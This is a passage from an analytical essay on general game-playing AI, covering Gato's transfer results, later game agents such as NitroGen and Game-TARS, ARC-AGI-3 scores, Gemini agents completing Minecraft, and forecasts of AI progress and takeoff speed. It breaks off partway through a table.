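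Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts. A network that started from random weights and trained only on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never built a stable stack.

This is transfer in the full sense, but the comparison does not show which part of the earlier training produced it. Gato had trained on roughly 400,000 recordings of block stacking, in which the arm had to grip, lift and release blocks in much the same way. The other network had to learn these movements from less than three hours of examples.

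Another experiment in simulation, again with the smaller network, distinguished between the two explanations. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned differently trained networks on new sets of blocks. The network trained only on block stacking did best overall. One trained only on the DeepMind Control Suite beat the network trained on the full mixture, both with no demonstrations of the new blocks and with a great many. Atari games and internet text therefore probably contributed little to the 60%, and a network trained on robot data alone might have done even better.

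### "The Game is Over"

Gato's release set off an argument about how close AI was to AGI, and some people now predicted that AGI would arrive sooner. The Next Web, a technology news site, published an opinion piece comparing Gato to a games console that can store 600 games. On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the Gato team, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

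De Freitas thought DeepMind had to do more than build a bigger Gato. His list of what remained included more efficient computation, better memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". He thought that solving these problems, rather than philosophical arguments about symbols, would deliver AGI. The remark about symbols was partly aimed at the view, which Marcus has long defended, that neural networks need built-in machinery for manipulating symbols.

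The paper supports part of his position. Reed and colleagues trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger ones performed much better after the same amount of training. But these measurements cover tasks the networks were trained on, so they show that a bigger network can store and use more of its teachers' skill. An AGI would also have to manage tasks for which nobody has prepared a teacher, and Gato's results on such tasks were mixed.

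Data was a particular problem because, although text is plentiful on the internet, nearly every new control task required someone to train a specialist or write a program that could already do it. One participant in the online discussion was 95% confident that nobody would build a Gato 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much data, because collecting the recordings would be too difficult. De Freitas had put data on his list, but calling the problem a matter of scale assumed that researchers would find a way to get enough of it.

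Marcus replied in his newsletter that Gato "remains stuck in the same land of unreliability" as earlier systems. He noted that de Freitas knew size alone was not enough, and argued that AI would have to learn from how people reason and understand the physical world. Gato's conversations and captions fit his description, but they are weak evidence about the limits of the approach because Gato was tiny compared with language models and trained mostly on other things. Boxing would have been a better example for him, because Gato's earlier training made it worse at learning that new game.

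### Was Gato a weak AGI?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that it would be fair to call Gato an AGI, though not a superintelligent one, and described it as "sub-human-level AGI". This description makes sense if generality means doing many different things with the same weights. No earlier network had combined so many kinds of input and action, and a person who scored half as well as an expert in hundreds of activities would seem impressively versatile.

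We would be impressed by that person because we would assume they could also learn the next activity. This assumption mostly fails for Gato. It needed further training to take on any of the four new tasks, and in Boxing its earlier training on other tasks hurt its performance. If generality includes learning new tasks, as it does in Chollet's definition of intelligence, Gato was hardly more general than the agents that produced its training data.

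Gwern instead thought Gato was significant because an ordinary transformer had learned to play games, control robots and handle text with no special measures to keep the tasks apart. A few years earlier, networks trained on several Atari games at once had tended to get worse at each of them, and researchers had needed careful engineering to make a single network play all the games even moderately well. Gato was real progress on this problem, although the drop from 44 games to 23 shows that combining tasks still hurt performance.

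A member of DeepMind's safety team was less surprised, because a network with 1.2 billion weights could in principle use 100 million of them for each of about ten domains, which would be plenty for tasks like these. Good performance on many tasks therefore did not require sharing knowledge between them. The researcher also expected separate networks that used each other as tools to be more useful economically, much as Drexler had argued, but thought single networks would take over more and more tasks as data and computing power grew.

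### A drive full of separate models

A machine-learning practitioner who writes under the name nostalgebraist sharply criticized Gato, comparing it to a cloud drive that holds all the specialist agents, with a short script for choosing which one to run. On this view, prompting Gato amounts to picking a file, and someone still has to fine-tune Gato for a new task, as they would a model from the drive.

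The argument can be set out as follows:

1. To train Gato, researchers must first have the specialists that produce its data.
2. For a new task, they could take the most closely related specialist and fine-tune it instead.
3. Related training helps most, and unrelated training helps little or does harm.
4. So training one network on everything adds an expensive step without a clear benefit.

The third premise matters most, and nostalgebraist overstated it by calling the paper's transfer results mostly or entirely negative. The cartpole and assembly results were positive, even compared with training on the same domain. The block-stacking and Boxing results do support the premise, and the DMLab result is neutral. On this evidence, the best training mixture would probably include many related tasks and leave out much of the rest, as nostalgebraist recommended.

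The drive would have had one advantage over Gato, because the networks stored on it would have kept their full strength. Sourbut pointed out that DQN's network had little more than a million weights, so 600 networks of that size would together be about as large as Gato or somewhat smaller. The Gato paper does not compare Gato with its teachers on size or on computation per decision. Sourbut thought that if Gato came out ahead in such a comparison, it might be best understood as a good technique for distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what others can do.

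Sourbut also guessed that the network might quickly recognise which domain it is in, then process each domain largely separately, like the script that picks a file. Reed and colleagues had examined the network's internal activity, halfway through its layers, on 11 tasks. Sequences from the same task formed distinct clusters, and clusters from related tasks lay close together. This is consistent with Sourbut's guess, but we would also expect it if related tasks shared some processing.

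The most direct reply was to the first premise. Researchers often can't access or use the source of a recording. No agent took the photographs in Gato's training data. Demonstrations can come from people, from a slow search program, or from an agent whose owners have deleted it. The BabyAI teacher relied on information hidden from ordinary players, so a copy of it would have needed that information too, while Gato learned to play without it.

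This reply shows that imitation can be useful even when storing a separate specialist for each task on a drive is impossible, but not why the imitator should learn Atari, robotics and text together. A network trained only on BabyAI recordings would also learn to act without the hidden information. nostalgebraist gave a similar answer and added that the results everyone was discussing came from the games and robots, where specialists did exist.

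Others argued that Gato was too small, and had trained on too few tasks, for much transfer to appear. If transfer grows with scale, the comparison with a drive full of separate files will eventually fail, because storing one file does not improve another. nostalgebraist agreed that this might happen but doubted that training on the broadest possible mixture of tasks would be the best use of the same computing power.

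One result in the paper supports the prediction. In simulated block stacking, larger networks generally adapted to new blocks with fewer demonstrations, and the smallest did clearly worse than the others. But Reed and colleagues used only the 364-million-weight version when they compared training mixtures to see whether unrelated tasks help, so the larger networks may simply have made better use of the block-stacking data. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to vary both network size and breadth of training, then try the networks on many unfamiliar tasks, as later experiments with unseen games began to do.

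## Testing single networks on games they have not seen, 2022 to 2026

Gato's developers held back one Atari game, Boxing, from training and found that the network then learned it less well than one that started from random weights. This left open whether training on many more games would help, which researchers can test by repeating the comparison with a larger training set and other games left out.

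The result also depends on how different the new game is. Luo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments in which Farebrother and colleagues found that an Atari policy could fail when the same game switched to another of its built-in modes. A new level usually keeps the controls and rules, while a new mode may change the rewards or the opponents.

### From Atari to commercial games

Lee and colleagues tested more unseen Atari games than Gato's team had. In 2022 they trained Multi-Game Decision Transformers on 41 games, then fine-tuned them on five others, according to Luo and colleagues. Like Gato, a decision transformer learns to predict the next action in a recording, but each recording also includes the total reward the player went on to earn. If one player scored 300 points from some position in Breakout and another scored 20, the network learns which actions go with each total. During play,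 the program sets a high total and the network imitates the better player. Recordings of weak play are therefore still useful for training, whereas Gato's team preferred to discard them.

Asking the network for a high score works only if the recordings include play that earns one, so someone has to supply recordings of a new game first. Fine-tuning on the five held-out games could therefore test whether the network learned faster from new examples, but not whether it could play a new game straight away. The five games also used the same console and joystick as the 41 training games, and commercial games in general vary much more.

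*Game-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an agent for that wider range. ByteDance took a network already trained on pictures and text and trained it further on more than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of play. The agent plays every game by moving the mouse, clicking its buttons and pressing keys. Some of the recorded players explained their thinking aloud, and the network learned from transcripts of these comments as well as from the players' actions.

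People often hold a key down for a long time, so more than 90% of the recorded actions repeat the one before. A network could predict most of them by always repeating itself, without learning when to do something else. The team therefore gave each action a weight in training:

weight = (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹

Here k is 1 for a new action, 2 for its first repeat, and so on. If a player holds "forward" for five steps and then jumps, the five steps have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, while the jump has a weight of 1. The jump makes up about a third of the total weight instead of a sixth.

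Game-TARS succeeded at Minecraft tasks about twice as often as the previous best agent. In 3D web games it had not trained on, it played almost as well as people who were also new to them, and it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in first-person shooters. These comparisons do not show how much practice at other games helped, because Game-TARS also differed from its rivals in its starting network and its controls.

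Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) also plays 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and follows a user's instructions. DeepMind tested it on held-out Minecraft tasks. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called the agent an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

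When an agent starts from a language model, an "unseen" game is one it has not practised, though the model's training text may have described that game or many like it. NitroGen provides a cleaner test because it takes no language input.

### NitroGen and the 52% improvement

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem that had limited Gato, the shortage of recordings with labelled actions. Some players post videos that show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The team trained a network to read these pictures, and it identified 96% of button states correctly. They then hid the gamepad so that the NitroGen model could not simply copy it. This gave them 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games, although 15 games had over 1,000 hours each and many had only a few.

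NitroGen takes a single screen image as input and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. To test it on a new game, Magne and colleagues removed one game from the training data, trained NitroGen on the rest, and fine-tuned it on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained on the new game from random weights, with the same data and computing power. They ran this test on two games, a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) seen from above at an angle and a 3D action role-playing game.

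| Held-out game | Tasks | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| Action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Navigation | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Tasks peculiar to the game | 5% |

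The paper's headline figure of "up to 52%" is therefore the result for one kind of task in one of the two games. It is also a relative improvement, meaning the success rate was 1.52 times that of the network trained from scratch. A relative improvement of 52% could be a rise from 10% to 15.2%, which leaves the agent failing most of the time, or from 50% to 76%, which makes it fairly dependable.

Relative improvements are also hard to compare between tasks. If the network trained from scratch already succeeds 80% of the time, even a perfect player can improve on it by only 25%. Different starting points could explain part of the gap between 52% for combat and 5% for tasks peculiar to the game. The percentages don't show how much practice the earlier training saved. Thirty more hours of recordings might have let the network trained from scratch catch up, and they would have been much cheaper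 to collect than the 40,000 hours used in the earlier training. Training on a thousand games makes more sense if developers can reuse the network for many new ones.

Even so, this is better evidence of transfer than Gato provided. The earlier training helped on average in both games, but less in the roguelike, whose look and mechanics were rarer in the training videos. As expected, combat and navigation benefited most, since they are common to many action games.

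### Controls carry over further than knowledge of a game

Luo and colleagues summarise a study in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the number of game worlds and the network size. Early in training, the networks improved in nearly all worlds, apparently because they were learning to use the controls. Later, they improved only in the training worlds and related ones. More varied training helped in related worlds but did little in distant ones. NitroGen's results fit this pattern, as does Gato's success with blocks of a different colour.

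Yi and colleagues report raw counts, which are easier to interpret than relative improvements. They trained a network with 4 billion weights to imitate rule-based programs on two or three browser games, then tested it on two others. It succeeded at the first task of each new game in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, while the best alternatives succeeded in 19 and 12. The gains are 23 and 40 percentage points, or 37% and 100% in relative terms. No method completed a second, longer task, which required more than the 100 steps the test allowed. On that task, the network's progress was about the same as the best alternative's in GeoDash (58.0% against 59.6%) and greater in Doodle Jump (39.4% against 24.3%).

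Training on more games also seems to help. For the Game2Player project, Jiang and colleagues had a coding agent turn web games into 568 training environments. After a network with 9 billion weights trained on 307 hours of play in them, its average progress on a separate benchmark rose from 30.0% to 53.1%.

Agents succeed more easily at a new task in a familiar game than in a new game. The agent Gamer, which had trained extensively on the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, reached 80.0% and 83.6% of the milestones in two side quests that its developers had left out of its training. Before its final stages of training, which included reinforcement learning, it had reached 34.4% and 47.9%. Those stages trained Gamer further on the same game, so the improvement doesn't show how well it would do in another.

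### Language models learn unfamiliar games

The broadest game players of 2026 are general-purpose language models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, beat the long role-playing game Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). People have written guides to FireRed for about two decades, so the model may have known much of what to do. The same model did very badly at ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the model could not have read about.

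ARC-AGI-3 is the interactive successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes the turn-based format. On each turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The player isn't told what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win, and has to find out by experimenting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, keeps some of the games hidden so that developers cannot train models on them.

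The score compares the number of actions a model uses on each level with the number used by people seeing the game for the first time. To get 100%, a model must complete every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The measure resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it counts only the experience a model gains inside the game and excludes the vast training that came before.

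Scores rose very quickly in 2026. The first two rows below come from Zeng and colleagues, and the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The rest come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Reported | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
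| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software around a model that passes it each observation, carries out its actions and controls what information it keeps. With ARC Prize's harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. It contains no information about the games.

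GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory was its main problem. With ARC Prize's harness, reducing the effort from maximum to medium cut its score from 62.7% to 38.6%. With the adapter, the same reduction cut it only from 98.6% to 98.4%. A model that loses its reasoning after each request presumably benefits more from extra effort because it has to work out the game again each time, instead of building on what it has already understood.

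Software alone does not explain GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, although Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it deserves the credit. The adapter clearly mattered, since the same weights scored 37 points lower without it. But OpenAI says that retaining the reasoning and compressing the history roughly tripled the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would raise its 13.33% on the public games, where it did better than on the unpublished ones, to about 40%. GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as much with similar help. It also scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC Prize's harness, assuming that this harness stayed the same between July and September.

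Other harnesses give the model more help with reasoning. Zeng and colleagues' Schema has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games. This score is somewhat inflated, because Schema used the stronger model to replay any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result. Writing code has also helped smaller models. The team Tufa Labs won an early prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, and later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

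GPT-6 Astra wrote out rules without a program like Schema to organise the work. ARC Prize found that it described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation. In one game it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. A written rule can cover moves that nobody has tried, whereas MuZero's learned model was reliable mainly for the moves that a sensible player would make.

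Gary Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users found faults in GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100%. Still, the ARC-AGI-3 results are the strongest evidence so far that a single network can learn unfamiliar games. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games for each new board game, while these models needed about as many actions as a person. But the games are small and turn-based, and the model receives an exact description of every square.

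### Four Gemini agents finish Minecraft

Minecraft is much larger and more complicated than an ARC-AGI-3 game, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. After DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, the computer scientist Jeff Clune told Scientific American that killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, would be an even bigger target. A team of AI agents from Google DeepMind killed the dragon in October 2026.

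*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four copies of a general-purpose coding agent entered a new, randomly generated world on Easy difficulty with one objective, to defeat the dragon. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The four agents' use of the model cost about $520 at introductory prices.

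The agents played by writing short JavaScript programs instead of seeing the screen and pressing keys. A program might tell an agent to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, carried out the actions and returned a text report, and the agent then wrote its next program. The agents talked through the game's chat and shared notes. Within the first 15 minutes, and without a human assigning roles, they had begun dividing up the work of finding food, mining diamonds, making tools and building a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld.

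To reach the dragon, a player needs objects called Eyes of Ender, which fly towards a hidden underground portal when thrown. One agent threw two eyes from different places and calculated where their paths would cross. The first path started at the map coordinates (17.5, −164.5), and for every metre of flight it moved 0.324 metres along the first axis and −0.946 along the second. A point t metres along it is therefore

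(17.5 + 0.324t, −164.5 − 0.946t)

The agent wrote a similar expression for the second path and solved for the point where the two paths crossed. That point was (432, −1376), about 1,280 metres along the first path and 43 metres from the real portal room.

The final fight took nearly 14 hours, about half of the run. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and about 21 hours into the run an agent pointed this out and found a way to reach them. The team climbed beside the pillars on stacks of dirt, destroyed all the crystals over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. Guides to Minecraft routinely explain what the crystals do, and Gemini's training data very probably included some of them. If so, the agents spent hours failing to use information the network had already learned.

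The agents were good at recovering from setbacks. When one drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, it and a teammate each told a third agent where the eyes were and when they would vanish. The third agent collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. The team also discovered a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting commands, wrote a fix and used it in 655 programs.

Faldor and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first completely autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents. Two community projects had recently reported killing the dragon, but with more help. In one, a Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, though on the harder Normal setting. The other used a fixed world chosen for fast play, on Peaceful difficulty. The DeepMind team added no game-specific tools or strategy of its own to the standard library. They describe only one run, their first attempt, which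 is not enough to show how often the agents would succeed.

### What the network knew, what it worked out and what the software supplied

Success in a game is hard to interpret without knowing where the necessary information came from.

| | Known from earlier training | Worked out during play | Supplied by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen in a held-out game | Common patterns of fighting and moving from other games; the new game itself from fine-tuning | Very little, since it sees one image at a time | Pauses while the network chooses its actions |
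| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | General reasoning, but no guides to the games | The rules, the goal and a plan | An exact grid, the legal actions and, with the adapter, a memory of earlier reasoning |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Minecraft | A great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer | The layout of the world, better ways to fight the dragon, reusable programs and a division of labour | Exact positions, route-finding and commands for basic actions |

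Mineflayer gave the agents advantages that no human player has by reporting blocks hidden behind solid rock and exposing the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. They also note that the run did not test whether Gemini could play a game it had never seen. ARC-AGI-3 tests this, but on a much smaller scale.

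Cupiał and colleagues measured how much ready-made commands help in the dungeon game NetHack. According to Luo and colleagues, agents with a library of skills written as code made nearly three times as much progress as agents limited to basic actions, and each game cost 86% less to run. Much of the work of adapting an agent to a new game may therefore be in connecting the network to the game. If people have to build that connection by hand for each game, a general network saves them less effort than they would expect from its scores.

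### Where the generalists still fall short

Language models are slow, which matters little in a turn-based puzzle but a great deal in most video games. On four public benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points when the game paused while it thought, but only 17.6 when the game kept running. Gamer's much smaller network, trained specifically on game play, dropped only from 33.9 to 29.5. The general model was better at choosing actions, but the situation had often changed by the time it chose one.

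Results on the RealtimeBench benchmark were similar. GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster decision-making model in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, while the faster model averaged 13.51. DQN made 15 decisions a second on Atari, so a player that took 19 seconds to respond would miss about 285 decisions.

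The Minecraft agents avoided part of this problem by writing programs that could run for half a minute without supervision. But each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the game kept going while the player read results and planned, which may help explain some of the 605 deaths.

The four agents also played far below expert level. They spent about 109 player-hours in total, while people who complete the main story take a median of 45 hours. The human speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes, less than 1/200 of the time the agents took.

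NitroGen has roughly the opposite strengths. It produces 16 actions at a time from a single image, but it cannot plan far ahead or follow instructions. Its developers also paused the games during tests. Some developers now combine a slow planner with a fast controller. In PUBG Ally, a computer-controlled teammate for the shooting game PUBG, a language model makes high-level choices while a faster layer handles movement and combat.

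## How long mastery took, and how forecasts based on it turned out

Computer chess took about half a century to get from beginner to superhuman level. AlphaZero covered the same range in under four hours. People cite both figures as evidence about the pace of AI, but they seem to support opposite conclusions.

### Forty-nine years and four hours

The half-century is the calendar time that passed while people worked on the problem. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the count in 1957 with the Bernstein program, the first complete chess program. It played at about a beginner's rating of 800, according to a diagram that gives no source. The count ends about 49 years later, in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, stood at 2,851. Deep Blue's win in 1997 doesn't count as the end point, because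 one short match does not establish who has the higher rating.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players. Programs were better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Ke Jie would have needed to beat the May version almost nine times in ten to match the newer one, so 2017 is a reasonable end point.

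The four hours are training time, the length of a single run of the method. A third measure is experience, the amount of play the program learns from.

| Measure | Chess, beginner to superhuman | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | About 49 years | New ideas, faster computers, and how many people work on the problem |
| Training time | Under 4 hours for AlphaZero | How many chips run at once |
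| Experience | Up to about 20 million games for AlphaZero | How much the method learns from each game |

(The 20 million assumes that AlphaZero played its 44 million training games at a steady rate over nine hours.)

The figures are compatible because AlphaZero's four hours of training began only after people had spent decades developing tree search, neural networks and fast chips. By AI Impacts' dating, chess programs had already been superhuman for 11 years, so AlphaZero didn't bring that milestone forward. The rate of progress also didn't change much when programs passed the best humans. Ratings rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558.

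When nothing yet works in a domain, calendar time is a better guide than training time to how long mastery will take, because most of the wait is for ideas and computing power. Training time becomes relevant once a suitable method exists, but someone still has to adapt the method. The most useful measure of the pace of AI is therefore the time between a method's appearance and its success in a new domain. AlphaGo Zero's combination of search and self-play succeeded in chess and shogi about seven weeks after DeepMind published it. Related methods succeeded in Atari games after two years, matrix multiplication after five and Olympiad proofs after almost seven. Nobody worked on those problems throughout each gap, so the gaps overstate how long the work took. But they were longest where researchers had the most to rebuild, and faster training would not have shortened them much.

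The choice of measure matters most for AI research. In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero's play did, the change would be extremely fast. But he expected slower growth, because he thought large jumps were rare in crowded fields.

### Researchers chose the domains

Researchers chose to test AlphaZero in domains that have a simulator and an exact score, both of which the method needs. This selection makes its mastery of several games weaker evidence of general capability.

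A small calculation shows by how much. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a method is either broad, in which case it would master 90% of the tasks that matter in an economy, or narrow, in which case it would master only 30%. We begin by giving "broad" a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The method then masters three tasks. If someone had drawn those tasks at random, the odds would become

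(1/9) × (0.9 / 0.3)³ = (1/9) × 27 = 3

and the probability that the method is broad would rise from 10% to 75%.

Now suppose researchers picked three tasks that suit the method. Even a narrow method would succeed at, say, 85% of such tasks:

(1/9) × (0.9 / 0.85)³ = (1/9) × 1.19 = 0.13

The probability rises only to about 12%. The same three successes are nearly worthless as evidence of breadth, because both theories predicted them.

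The calculation also treats the three results as independent. Chess, shogi and Go are so alike that an algorithm that masters one is likely to master the others under either theory, so even the 75% is too high for them. The evidence would be much weaker still if a laboratory had tried ten domains and published only the three successes.

Although researchers chose the test cases, three successes in games with exact rules are still good evidence for the narrower conclusion that the method will master another such game, because they come from the group we want to predict. Developers can also enlarge that group by turning other tasks into games with exact rules, as they did with mathematical proof, so forecasters have to consider how many more tasks can be converted.

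### Was AlphaGo a jump?

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate between the two, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a sudden improvement over earlier Go programs, while Christiano cited chess engines, which had improved smoothly.

Christiano tried to measure how big a jump AlphaGo made. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, where a stone is a unit of handicap that he treated as worth about 230 rating points. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, which is close to the trend. On this estimate, reaching the level of the best humans soon afterwards was not a large departure from the trend.

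AlphaGo Zero is harder to fit to the trend. By DeepMind's ratings it was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of the trend in 2017

Christiano subtracted at least two years from DeepMind's lead to account for its faster hardware, and noted that ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate gains at the top. He had first guessed that DeepMind was about five years ahead, but ended at about ten and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger". Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones, suspecting that someone had looked for a measure that made the past seem predictable. Christiano answered that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo.

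AlphaGo was a jump, though most of it came above human level. Christiano's explanation was that very few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind put in far more effort and computing power. He gave a similar account of EfficientZero. Many more people had worked on chess. AI Impacts estimates AlphaZero's chess rating in 2017 at just under 3,500, while the best engine on a long-running Swedish list had 3,529 in 2019. The two scales may not match exactly, but there is no sign of a ten-year lead. The same method produced a large jump in Go and little or none in chess, which favours Christiano's explanation.

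They also disagreed about how surprised forecasters had been. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. A reader found that the forecast on the site Good Judgment Open was 65% on 8 March 2016, the day before the match, and had been fairly stable since early February. The forecast on Metaculus, a similar site, was 64%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on those sites and that he remembered the superforecasters in particular. He may have seen individual forecasts of 20%, but over 80% of forecasters on Metaculus seem to have given AlphaGo a higher chance than that.

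The correction removes one piece of evidence that the March result was a surprise. It has less bearing on the size of the jump, because by March forecasters already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, which DeepMind had announced in January. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had extended the existing trend and suggested that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, but they did so in about two years.

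### A forecast with an Atari game in it

One long-running forecast depends directly on combining games with language. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the question to Metaculus users that January. A comment on Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, quotes the criteria. A single system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by typed conversation;
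- score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks, for example, what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The last item is the game in which DQN and MuZero failed. Agent57 passed the human score in that game later in 2020, but the item allows only 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames. Even MEME, Agent57's much more efficient successor, was allowed 18 times as many frames.

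The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the earlier medians, and Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives the median for January 2025.

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| 2022, before Gato | October 2042 | 20 |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | Under 3 |
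| January 2025 | December 2026 | 2 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 1 |

One forecaster, who had predicted 2034 when the community predicted 2042, moved to 2026 after the news of Gato. The forecaster explained that the main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine "wordy things" and game playing in a single system. If researchers found that combination dull, a system might not meet the criteria until long after it was technically possible. Gato showed that a leading laboratory was interested.

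That is a sensible reason to change a forecast about this question, but it concerns what researchers choose to build. Gato was weak at both conversation and Atari, so the change in the forecast is weak evidence of how soon AI would become generally capable.

Gato cannot explain the whole fall to 2026 either, since GPT-4 and several other large models came out in the same period. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that Metaculus's AGI forecasts had drifted later throughout 2021, then reversed sharply around December, five months before Gato. The commenter could not think of a result that would explain the timing.

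The question was still open in October 2026. Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the AI commentator Ethan Mollick said in February that only the Atari game remained and that different models had met the other three criteria: GPT-3 for the Winograd test, GPT-4 for the SAT and GPT-4.5 for the Turing test.

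Forecasters in 2023 expected this milestone by January 2026, which proved too early even though AI improved faster over that period than nearly everyone predicted. AI passed the language tests first, though they must have looked like the hard part in 2020. The remaining obstacle is a 1984 platform game. Language models that win other games might well be able to learn it, but companies have little reason to spend effort on it.

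Leong's readers had warned about this. One pointed out that the criteria are technical benchmarks that matter little in themselves, and that people assume they will coincide with the changes they care about. Another thought the forecasts were no better than chance, and Metaculus's record gave this some support. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 13 AI questions, the community's forecasts a year ahead averaged 0.254. The site's own forecasts, which combine individual predictions differently, averaged 0.107. Thirteen questions are too few to judge either set of forecasts with much confidence.

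### Scoring Yudkowsky and Hanson

The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after GPT-4 appeared, reviews the pair's arguments from 2008 to 2013 for claims that later events could test. It finds Hanson slightly ahead. The right-hand column below compares some of its verdicts with what the game-playing systems suggested.

| Question | Better forecast | What the games suggested |
|---|---|---|
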